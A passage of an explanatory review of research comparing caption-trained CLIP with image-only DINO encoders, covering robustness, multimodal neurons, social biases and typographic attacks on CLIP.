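This is the cleanest of the small comparisons, but it used only 20 passes through 10 million images. Counting repeats, that is 200 million images, one sixty-fourth of what OpenAI used for CLIP. A difference at that scale could shrink or grow with more training.

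### Image pairs on which CLIP and DINO disagree

Liu and colleagues compared the two matched encoders by searching the training images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or a written word, even when they differed in style or setting, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. DINO was also less affected by changes in orientation.

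These pairs were chosen from the extremes, so they indicate the kind of disagreement but not how common it is. Liu and colleagues therefore added two small numerical tests. In the first, each image contained a different letter or digit, and the average similarity between images was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP. In the second, the images contained simple patterns such as grids and dots, and the average was 0.478 for DINO and 0.497 for CLIP. They infer that CLIP separates written symbols better and DINO separates patterns better.

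The second inference rests on a difference of 0.019. Comparing raw similarities between models is also risky, because one model's embeddings may all lie closer together than the other's, whatever the images show. The same problem affects the fixed thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. Comparisons within each model are safer. The images of different symbols are more similar to each other than those of different patterns, by 0.40 in DINO and 0.22 in CLIP. This still suggests that CLIP is more sensitive than DINO to which symbol an image contains, although the two sets of images also differ in other ways.

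### "Brazil" and "accident" features

Differences in similarity don't reveal what features the encoders use. Stevens and colleagues looked for these features by comparing their sparse autoencoder for CLIP with one for DINOv2. They trained both autoencoders on ImageNet photographs.

One CLIP feature responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not to the Belgian flag. A third responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The images in each group have little in common visually, but their captions could easily use the same word.

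Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's autoencoder for the features closest to CLIP's Brazil and "accident" features. One responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly were of lamps. The closest match for "accident" missed some of the crash pictures, and its strongest ImageNet examples did not show crashes. Checking the strongest examples was useful because a feature can respond to a handful of Brazilian pictures for reasons unrelated to Brazil.

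Stevens and colleagues credit language supervision for the difference. Their comparison can't establish this, because CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different images. CLIP's 400 million web images may have included more flags, landmarks and crashes than DINOv2's curated set of 142 million. The researchers also picked the examples by hand and chose the autoencoders' settings by inspecting the resulting features.

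Failing to find a single "Brazil" feature in DINOv2 is also weak evidence that the encoder lacks the information. The autoencoder may have split the concept among several features, and Stevens and colleagues report that DINOv2 spreads the crash pictures over several visual patterns, such as crumpled metal. A linear probe for "Brazil" could combine such features. Running probes and autoencoders on the two encoders that Liu and colleagues trained would remove the difference in training data.

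### When a caption beats an altered copy of the image

Earlier matched studies compared CLIP with SimCLR, an image-only method that uses nearly the same contrastive loss but matches two altered copies of an image instead of an image and its caption. The copies are cropped and recoloured, so they differ in position, scale and colour but share most of the image's other content, whereas a caption shares only what its writer mentioned.

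Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR using the same images, the same ResNet-50 image encoder and the same alterations of the input images. Matching the alterations mattered because CLIP's own simpler ones lowered its average accuracy by about 10%. The researchers trained both methods on the roughly 120,000 photographs in COCO, which have five captions each, and averaged the accuracy of linear probes over 12 other classification datasets. SimCLR reached 56.0%. CLIP reached 57.5% with one fixed caption per image and 61.3% when training drew one of the five captions at random each time.

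Captions helped only when the training set was large enough. CLIP did worse than SimCLR when trained on fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions (filtered web images with their alternative text) or 500,000 from YFCC (Flickr photographs with titles written by users). Above these sizes CLIP did better, and giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap. The experiments stopped at 2 million images, so they don't show whether a larger number would close it.

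Two properties of the captions account for much of the difference between datasets. The first is how fully a caption describes what is visible. One image-caption pair from COCO was about as useful as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. The researchers also trained CLIP on 100,000 YFCC images with different sets of captions. With the users' titles, it scored 34.7%, far below SimCLR's 55.5%. With one caption per image written by BLIP, a captioning model, it scored 54.8%, and with five it scored 58.8%. BLIP had learned from many captioned images, so its captions may have brought in knowledge that the 100,000 titles did not contain. Even so, changing only the captions raised CLIP's score by at least 20 points, which is strong evidence that the words matter.

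The second property is consistency. Santurkar and colleagues generated captions for COCO from its lists of objects. Captions that named every object, always with the same word, gave a score of 59.2%. The score fell to 57.7% when captions named a random subset of the objects, and to 56.6% when they also varied the words. Cai and colleagues' theorem does not cover random omission, which lowered the score moderately here. Drawing from five such captions per image raised the score to 58.9%, presumably because one caption mentions what another omits. Five human captions gave a higher score still, so human captions contain useful information beyond the names of objects.

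*SLIP* (2021) combined CLIP's loss, which uses captions, with SimCLR's, which uses altered copies of images, and trained on 15 million YFCC images. The combination did better than either method alone. In the same experiments, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy was 10.5 points lower after training on YFCC than after training on ImageNet, which showed how much image-only methods of that time depended on their training data.

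### Robustness and the choice of images

Classifiers trained on ImageNet make more mistakes on new photographs of the same categories. On ImageNetV2, a test set collected later to resemble the original, they typically lose 12 percentage points of accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose only 6. Many people attributed this robustness to language.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested that explanation. A more accurate model usually does better on the new photographs too, so they measured how far a model exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. For a model $f$ this effective robustness is

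$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It gives the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

The researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP on the photographs paired with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their class labels. On most tests the two kinds of model were about equally robust at a given ImageNet accuracy, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder improved accuracy but did not raise effective robustness.

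A second experiment kept the web images but removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took a SimCLR encoder trained on 15 million YFCC images and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for CLIP trained on all 15 million pairs, and its effective robustness was similar. This training still used language, because the labels came from the captions, but it shows that the full sentences and a text encoder added little. Varying the text prompts in more than a hundred ways and using several other contrastive losses also did not explain CLIP's robustness.

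Additional words in captions can also lower accuracy. When CLIP trained on the photographs with recovered text, it reached 31.5% on ImageNet with titles, descriptions and tags as captions, but 50.5% when every caption was just the category name in a zero-shot template. The template captions name exactly the categories being tested, while a Flickr description may be mostly about the occasion or the photographer.

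Liu and colleagues' matched models are consistent with the main result. CLIP scored 53.0% on ImageNetV2 and DINO scored 53.5%, and their scores on ImageNet itself were also nearly equal.

### Image-only training on two billion web images

None of these comparisons used more than 15 million images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues trained CLIP and DINOv2 on the same 2 billion web images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data, at five sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They call the image-only models Web-DINO. They connected each frozen encoder to the same language model (Llama-3 8B), trained the connection and the language model in the same way for every encoder, and tested the result on 16 sets of questions about images. Four of these sets require reading text, charts or documents. Each score below is an average.

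| Encoder parameters | All questions, Web-DINO | All questions, CLIP | Text and charts, Web-DINO | Text and charts, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

CLIP hardly improves with size, while Web-DINO improves with each increase in size and overtakes CLIP overall at 5 billion parameters. Its lead comes mostly from questions about spatial and other visual detail, where the largest Web-DINO scores 61.5 and the largest CLIP 55.4. On text and charts, CLIP's lead narrows from 13 points to 4 as the models grow. Web-DINO caught up with CLIP on text and charts, scoring 39.4, when the researchers trained its largest model on 8 billion images in four passes through the collection.

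The kind of training images matters as well as the number. Web-DINO models trained on ImageNet scored about 46 overall, regardless of model size. In *SLIP*, by contrast, SimCLR did better after training on ImageNet, but it was tested on ImageNet classification.

Fan and colleagues also used a small vision-language model to select images containing charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. The 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO scored 40.4 on text and charts after training only on these images, up from 26.8, and beat the CLIP model of the same size trained on the full collection. The comparison favours Web-DINO, because CLIP might also have improved if trained on the same selection. But the result shows that an encoder can learn to represent text well without captions if enough of its training images contain text.

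Language still played a part in these experiments. MetaCLIP's creators selected images by matching their captions against a list of words, so captions influenced which images Web-DINO received. The language model also learned from millions of questions and answers how to use the encoder's features. Separately, DINO-type training processes several crops of each image, so the amount of computation can differ even when the number of images is the same. These caveats don't weaken the finding that an image-only loss can produce features as useful to a language model as CLIP's, but they make it harder to claim that the whole system doesn't need captions.

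### Word meaning without captions

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the two largest DINOv3 models represent word meaning, even though they were trained without captions or labels. This is unexpected because representing what words mean, unlike reading text, would seem to require language.

They printed each of 1,561 words, names and invented words on the same 96 photographs. For every printed word $w$ on a photograph $x_s$, they made a control image with a scrambled texture $\tilde{w}_s$ in place of the letters. The average difference between the embeddings,

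$$\hat{\tau}_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde{w}_s)\right],$$

isolates the effect of the intact word. Here $f$ is the image encoder and $\oplus$ means printing one thing on another. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary gives the word's direction, and the researchers then looked for each word's nearest neighbours.

Both large DINOv3 models placed the capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 candidates for 60% of the 60 countries. A base-sized CLIP did so for 55% and a base-sized SigLIP 2 for 18%. DINOv2 and the 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO did so for at most 2%, the same as an untrained network. Spelling can't explain the result, because countries and their capitals share about as many letters as random pairs of words of the same length. Synonyms were harder for CLIP, which found 20% of them, and for the largest DINOv3, which found 10%. Text-only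 encoders found about 70%.

The word directions also point towards pictures of the things they name. CLIP is known for neurons that respond to a concept in both photographs and writing, and DINOv3's embeddings show a looser connection of this kind. The researchers compared the directions for 200 printed category names with the average embeddings of photographs from 1,000 categories. The right category was among the ten nearest for 85.5% of names in CLIP, 64.5% in DINOv3-H, the second-largest DINOv3 model, and 32.5% in the largest. The researchers can't explain why the largest model does worse than DINOv3-H.

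These models differ from CLIP in size and data, so the study does not measure how much captions contribute, but it shows that captions are not the only possible source of word meaning. DINOv3 was trained mainly on images from public Instagram posts, and many of those images presumably contain text. A poster with "Germany" and "Berlin" on it offers some of the same information as a sentence that mentions both. Gjølbye and colleagues consider text in images a possible source of word meaning but have not established that it is one.

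DINOv3 still has difficulty with text. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the models, reports that the largest one recognises street signs, logos and products far better than DINOv2 but remains well behind a caption-trained encoder, and attributes this gap to the lack of image-text pairs in training. *RADIO1D* (2026) also describes DINOv3 as weak at reading text, but strong on tasks that need a prediction for every part of an image. In its tests, DINOv3's individual patch vectors identified an image's ImageNet category better on average than SigLIP 2's, but SigLIP 2 had three unusual patch vectors that summarised the whole image. An encoder that looks weak patch by patch may therefore hold the same information in a few patches.

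### Which claims about language survive

The claim that language makes CLIP robust has the least support, since models trained on the same images are about equally robust with or without full captions. Encoders can also learn to represent text and word meaning without captions, but captions let a smaller encoder learn to represent text from fewer images. Web-DINO needed more parameters and more passes through the data to match what CLIP achieved with 1 billion parameters.

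Captions also seem to help with distinctions that people regularly put into words, such as car models. The evidence for this is good at 10 million images, but Fan and colleagues did not test car or bird recognition, so it is unclear whether image-only training would catch up on those tasks too. It is plausible that captions produce more abstract features, such as "Brazil" or "accident", and this fits the pairs that Liu and colleagues found, but it has not been tested on encoders trained on the same images.

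At any scale, DINO's training produces no text encoder, so Web-DINO cannot classify images from category names alone without further training on text. This appears to make CLIP easier to interpret, because researchers can try to name its features with its own text embeddings.

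## Neurons that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and writing

In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that each responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person, such as the actress Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, and called a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same subject in these forms. These neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, which receives a written name as pixels.

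Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP ResNets, just before attention pooling condenses the image into one embedding. They worked mostly with RN50x4, a mid-sized model with 2,560 neurons in that layer. For each neuron, they looked at the images that activated it most and ranked English words, rendered as pictures, by how strongly they activated it. They also used feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation.

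The tools have different weaknesses. Top-activating images can show only what the dataset contains, and they often share several features, so it can be unclear which one the neuron responds to. Rendered words come close to labelling the neuron, but they test only its response to writing. Feature visualization doesn't depend on a dataset, but its images can be hard to recognise.

### People and places

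The best-known example is a neuron for Spider-Man. It responds to photographs of people in the costume, to comics and drawings, to real spiders and to the written word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues compare it with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

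CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton.

Region neurons respond to places, from a whole hemisphere down to a single city. They respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces of the region's most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the matching part of an unlabeled world map. In RN50x4, 64 neurons (2.5%) had only geographic terms among their five most activating words. Including neurons with less explicit words, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron, brings the researchers' conservative estimate to about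 4%, and a looser definition could double it.

How often a place appears in the data doesn't fully explain which regions get a neuron. Every model has one for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom. Goh and colleagues suggest that a country is less likely to get its own neuron when it fits into a larger group, as the United Kingdom fits into Europe.

### From the strongest examples to the whole range

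A neuron's strongest examples are a tiny and unusual part of what activates it. To examine the rest, Goh and colleagues estimated the probability that an image belongs to a category, given how strongly it activates the neuron:

$$P(\text{category}\mid\text{activation}\approx a).$$

The researchers divided the range between the neuron's lowest and highest activations into equal intervals and sampled a fixed number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the model to fill the extreme intervals. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing the activations. The resulting conditional-probability plot shows the share of each category at each activation level.

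The researchers labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron. Of those that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures and political symbols. (Such values are less rare than in a normal distribution, because neuron activations have much thicker tails.) The neuron fires more weakly for close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its activation is negative for images related to black and gay rights. Only four of the labelled images were of that kind, so the researchers checked 20 more from a web search, which gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. They measured these values before ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero, so the next layer receives the same input whether the response is strongly or weakly negative.

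The plots show what fraction of the images that strongly activate the neuron depict Trump (precision), but not what fraction of Trump images activate it strongly (recall). Suppose 1,000 of a million images show a certain politician, and a neuron responds strongly to 100 of them and to five unrelated images. Images of the politician then make up 95% of the top activation interval. The other 900 may fall among 900,000 images with activations near zero, where they make up 0.1% and are too few to see in the plot. To address this, Goh and colleagues also searched the web for photographs of named people giving speeches and measured the neuron's response to each person.

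Top examples were most misleading for a neuron that the researchers associate with East Africa. When they labelled more than 400 images for it, they found that the strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium ones mostly tracked the ethnicity of the people pictured. This may be because flags are strong evidence of a place but rare, while people's appearance is weak evidence but present in every photograph of people. Medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so someone who saw only the top images would call this a neuron for national symbols and miss most of what it responds to. The regional label is also doubtful, because the country name that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa.

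### What counts as interpretable

Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%) and 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable facets, and could not yet make sense of the remaining 6%. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling 50 neurons out of thousands, but not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same neurons differently.

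It is hard to judge what these neurons represent because they respond to loose associations. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires for Michelle Obama, one for morning fires for breakfast, and one for Hitler fires weakly for German food. A "mental illness" neuron responds most to words such as "depression" and "therapy", and less to drugs and sad faces. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to the topics that language models learn from words that occur together. The researchers avoid the term "concept neuron", which might encourage people to read too much into the neurons.

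If any association counts, a sufficiently broad label can make almost any neuron look interpretable. A stricter test is whether the label predicts the neuron's response to new images. The boundary between neurons that respond to one concept and polysemantic neurons is also unclear. Some polysemantic neurons in CLIP are "conjoined", meaning that they respond to superficially linked concepts, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

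Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a test of this kind on nine models, including two CLIP models. Participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. Feature visualizations helped less. The new images were the ones in ImageNet that activated the neuron most and least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, accuracy for a CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. Participants had understood the extremes of a neuron's behaviour much better than the rest, a problem the East Africa neuron also illustrates.

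Even the 80% accuracy may overstate how well participants understood the neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for the ordinary ResNet-50 but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the neuron. Participants were still right 60% of the time, presumably because the weakly activating examples let them rule out one of the choices.

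Colin and colleagues then asked people to describe features in their own words, where each feature was a direction found by a sparse autoencoder instead of a neuron. People's descriptions of the same feature agreed less for CLIP (average similarity 0.44) than for a classifier of the same size trained on labels (0.52). Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, since people were most confident about DINOv2, whose features had the lowest agreement of the six models tested. Researchers who judge neurons by inspection could be overconfident too, so the 76% is better read as the share of neurons with a plausible label than as the share whose behaviour someone can predict.

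### Combining neurons

CLIP matches images to many more emotion words than it has emotion neurons. Goh and colleagues explain this by treating the last step of the image encoder as approximately linear. If $\mathbf{a}$ holds the activations of the last convolutional layer and $\mathbf{y}$ is a text embedding, the similarity between image and text is then, apart from rescaling,

$$\mathbf{a}^{\top}W\mathbf{y}.$$

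Here $W$ is a fixed matrix derived from the model's weights. Each entry of $W\mathbf{y}$ shows how much one neuron's activation raises or lowers the match with the text. The researchers computed $W\mathbf{y}$ for phrases such as "I am feeling jealous" and looked for a few neurons that distinguished each emotion from the others. "Jealous" combined the neurons for success and grumpy, "bored" those for relaxed and grumpy, and "surprised" those for celebration and shock. "Intimate" combined those for soft smile and heart, with a negative weight on the one for sick.

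These sums describe which neurons help an image match the word, but they don't show that CLIP can recognise a jealous person. The researchers also edited the sums by hand to remove neurons that responded to pairs of adjacent letters or words. As a check, they raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This supports the largest term in each sum more than the others.

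Small combinations of neurons can also identify objects. Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier that used on average only three neurons for each ImageNet category. The right category was among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time. This accuracy is low for a modern classifier but high for so few neurons, which suggests that many neurons correspond closely to categories people use. Some of the groupings were recognisable, such as birds, dogs and string instruments.

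The linear approximation assigns each neuron one fixed direction in the shared space. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) found this too simple for RN50x16, a larger CLIP ResNet. The heads of the attention pooling layer weight image positions differently, so a neuron's contribution to the embedding varies with the image. Replacing every neuron's contribution with its single main direction lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 70.7% to 66.9%. Doing the same for each neuron-head pair did not lower accuracy.

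Some neuron-head pairs are also more specific than the neuron alone. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its pairing with one attention head contributes most for images of butterfly patterns on clothing. Many pairs remain polysemantic. A label that describes what activates a neuron may therefore not fully describe the neuron's effect on the embedding.

### Social associations

Some of the combinations contain stereotypes. In Goh and colleagues' analysis, "accepted" draws on a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" on one for overweight people and "pressured" on one for Asian culture. The researchers also found an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and another neuron that responds to words such as "terrorism" and "attack" and to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether this last association went beyond a single neuron, they compared the model's activations for words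 rendered as images, after subtracting the average activation over 10,000 words. Apart from words containing "terror", the closest match to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

The captions are a likely source. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, the image collection used to train several OpenCLIP models. Among images with crime-related words in their captions, people perceived as Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the collection overall, and people perceived as Black were 51% more common.

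To test whether such patterns carry over to the model, Girrbach and colleagues studied more than 2,000 words for types of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they measured how often captions containing it accompany images of women, and how much closer CLIP places the word to images of women than to images of men. In a linear fit, the first measure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on the test images. This is strong evidence that CLIP's gender associations largely follow its training pairs, although the study didn't test this by changing the data and retraining the model. The same analysis for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not perceived as white.

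The associations may also be concentrated in certain parts of the encoder. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) identifies attention heads in ViT-L/14 that carry gender information into predictions of people's occupations. Removing these heads reduced the disparities between genders and improved accuracy, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have the same effect.

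### Making images that activate a neuron

Feature visualization works poorly for multimodal neurons. An image optimised to activate the Spider-Man neuron might mix a mask, a spider and some lettering into something unrecognisable, or show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or architecture. They collected pictures of the theme and trained a linear probe on an early layer to distinguish them from ordinary images. The method then looks for the image $x$ that maximises

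$$f(g(x))+\mathbf{w}^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

Here $g$ is the network up to the early layer, $f$ is the rest of the network up to the neuron, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, the gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each early activation affects the neuron, so the term favours activations that both fit the theme and drive the neuron. Adding the probe's score without the gradient gave much worse images.

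With the face theme, for example, visualizations of the emotion neurons showed smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. The researcher chooses the theme, so the presence of a face doesn't show that the neuron mainly responds to faces, but the kind of face is informative. Goh and colleagues also had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, and could not say why.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that optimised images and top-activating images are both biased samples. Optimisation can drift away from anything that looks natural, while a set of top images can change considerably with a small change in the cutoff. They propose sampling images from

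$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation of the feature and $\beta$ sets how strongly the samples favour high activation. Raising $\beta$ shifts the samples gradually, without a cutoff. In practice a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, stands in for $p$. The researchers tested the method on DINOv3, so its value for CLIP's multimodal neurons is still unknown.

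### Other layers and vision transformers

Multimodal neurons also occur before the last layer. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) used 495,000 images of colour words in which the word's meaning, the letters and the background were three different colours, such as "red" written in blue on green. Some neurons in a CLIP ResNet responded to the same colour whether it was named by the word, used for the letters or used for the background. These neurons appeared in shallower layers than the person and region neurons, which makes sense because colour is a simpler property. The paper wrongly states that CLIP's image encoder was first trained on ImageNet, but the measurements don't depend on this.

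In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) extended feature visualization to vision transformers. The method worked inside the MLP blocks, after the non-linear function, where each token has 3,072 activations instead of 768. It produced only fine, meaningless patterns for the vectors that attention heads use to compute their weights and outputs. The researchers suspect that the network has to pack more properties together in these smaller vectors.

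Researchers found features in CLIP's transformers unlike any they saw in transformers trained as classifiers. One, which they call a "morbidity" feature, responds to skulls, tombstones, bloody weapons and zombies. Another responds to disco balls, loudspeakers and record players, which look little alike but are all connected with music. Others respond to scenes photographed from above or to many copies of the same object.

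Another feature responds to pictures made of adjacent images, and Ghiasi and colleagues link it to captions such as "before and after". But it may simply detect a sharp boundary between two images. Kamath and colleagues found that OpenCLIP scores near chance on before-or-after relations, which is a reason to prefer this simpler explanation. The comparison with classifiers also can't separate the effect of captions from that of the training images.

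Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 matches icons to abstract words such as "angry". They approximated each MLP block with a sum of learned directions, much as a sparse autoencoder does for activations, and traced contributions backwards from the model's score for the word. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for concrete things, such as fire, often linked them to "angry". Adding strong noise to features that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the right word to about a seventh, while adding the same noise to random features had almost no effect.

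CLIP processed icons that consisted mainly of the written word differently, going from simple shapes to features for text. A photograph and a word can therefore lead to the same concept through largely separate computations. Because of this separation, a written word can also override what the rest of the image shows, which typographic attacks exploit.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether caption statistics explain these routes. For each abstract word, they compared the importance of a concrete concept in the model with how strongly the two words go together in captions. The average correlation was only about 0.07, so they conclude that the routes aren't a simple product of the words in the captions. This seems to conflict with Girrbach and colleagues' results, but that study counted what the images showed, whereas Ding and colleagues counted only words. Someone who captions a picture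 of a burning, scowling face "angry" has little reason to mention the fire, so CLIP could learn to associate fire with anger from images and captions together, even if the two words rarely appear in the same caption.

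## How written words in an image override what it shows

Goh and colleagues printed "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP classified it as an iPod with a probability of 95.5%, compared with 0.2% for "meerkat". They used the term "typographic attack" for placing a written word in an image to make a model misclassify it. A handwritten label can be enough, so an attacker needs no access to the model.

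### Why matching captions teaches reading

Reading the text in images helps CLIP match them to their captions, although the training objective doesn't explicitly require it, because that text often recurs in the caption. For example, the caption of a book cover usually contains the title, so an encoder that recognises the printed title can pick out the right caption from a batch of 32,768 without recognising anything else in the picture. The same skill works on posters, products and screenshots.

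*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He et al., 2023) measured how often this shortcut is available in LAION-2B. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images, and in 61% of those, at least one detected word also appeared in the caption.

They then painted out the shared words and measured how similar the images were to their captions in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.299. When they instead painted out random areas, using the outlines of text from other images, it fell only to 0.334. At CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, this difference of 0.035 changes the odds of the right caption against any given wrong one by a factor of $e^{3.5}$, about 33, if the similarity to the wrong caption stays the same.

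LAION's statistics partly reflect how the dataset was filtered. Its creators used OpenAI's CLIP, which could already read text in images, to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. OpenAI's own collection may have contained less text shared between images and captions. Lin and colleagues provided better evidence that captions teach reading by training CLIP models on subsets of LAION with different amounts of shared text. Models trained on captions that repeat the text in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. Learning to read from captions may also explain why CLIP does better than DINO on questions that require reading.

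### How often the written word wins

To measure typographic attacks on many images, Goh and colleagues printed the same text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear probe on the CLIP ResNet RN50x4 then classified them. An attack counted as successful if it changed the top prediction to the target category.

| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
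|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These rates are probably higher than an average word would produce, because the researchers looked for texts that would work. They found some by inspecting neurons that respond to writing, and others by trying short category names.

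The probe didn't use the text encoder, so the confusion must already be present in the image encoder's features. Text can cause this confusion even when it doesn't name the category. For example, the neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs and to the words "price" and "cheap".

Another of their tests was modelled on the Stroop effect, described in 1935, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP had a very high error rate when it classified such words by ink colour. It does the same amount of computation for every image, so it can't take longer over harder ones. These errors are harder to interpret than the attacks, though. People taking the test know that they should ignore the word, whereas zero-shot classification only selects the text that best fits the image, and "green" is a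 reasonable caption for the word "green" printed in red.

Larger encoders are still vulnerable. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenCLIP models on 1,000 images with misleading text. The smallest, ViT-B/16, named the object in 56.3% of cases and the written word in 30.8%. The figures were 53.4% and 42.0% for the much larger ViT-H/14, and 61.0% and 32.5% for the largest, ViT-bigG/14.

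### Spelling and meaning

An encoder could recognise a written word by its letters, by its meaning or by both. Goh and colleagues looked for the nearest neighbours of words rendered as images, again after subtracting the average over many words. (Without this step, "terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, because all the images share black text on a white background.)

CLIP's image encoder seems to mix meaning with spelling. The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". Those of "Xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation" as well as "Box" and "Lightbox". Some neurons respond mainly to letter patterns such as "-ing", and the researchers suspect that these neurons help to represent words the model can't fully read.

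CLIP's ability to read also depends on the language. It recognises Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script and activates the matching region neurons, but Goh and colleagues found no case where it connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. This fits the idea that CLIP learned to read from captions, because OpenAI had filtered the training data to be in English.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether CLIP's ability to read can be separated from the rest of its image embedding. They first used the image encoder alone to match photographs with pictures of category names. It chose the right name for 15.6% of scene photographs, with 365 categories, and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 categories. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 0.1%. So the image encoder gives a picture of the word "playground" and a photograph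 of a playground somewhat similar embeddings. Matching photographs with the text encoder's embeddings of the names was much more accurate, at 37.3% and 56.7%.

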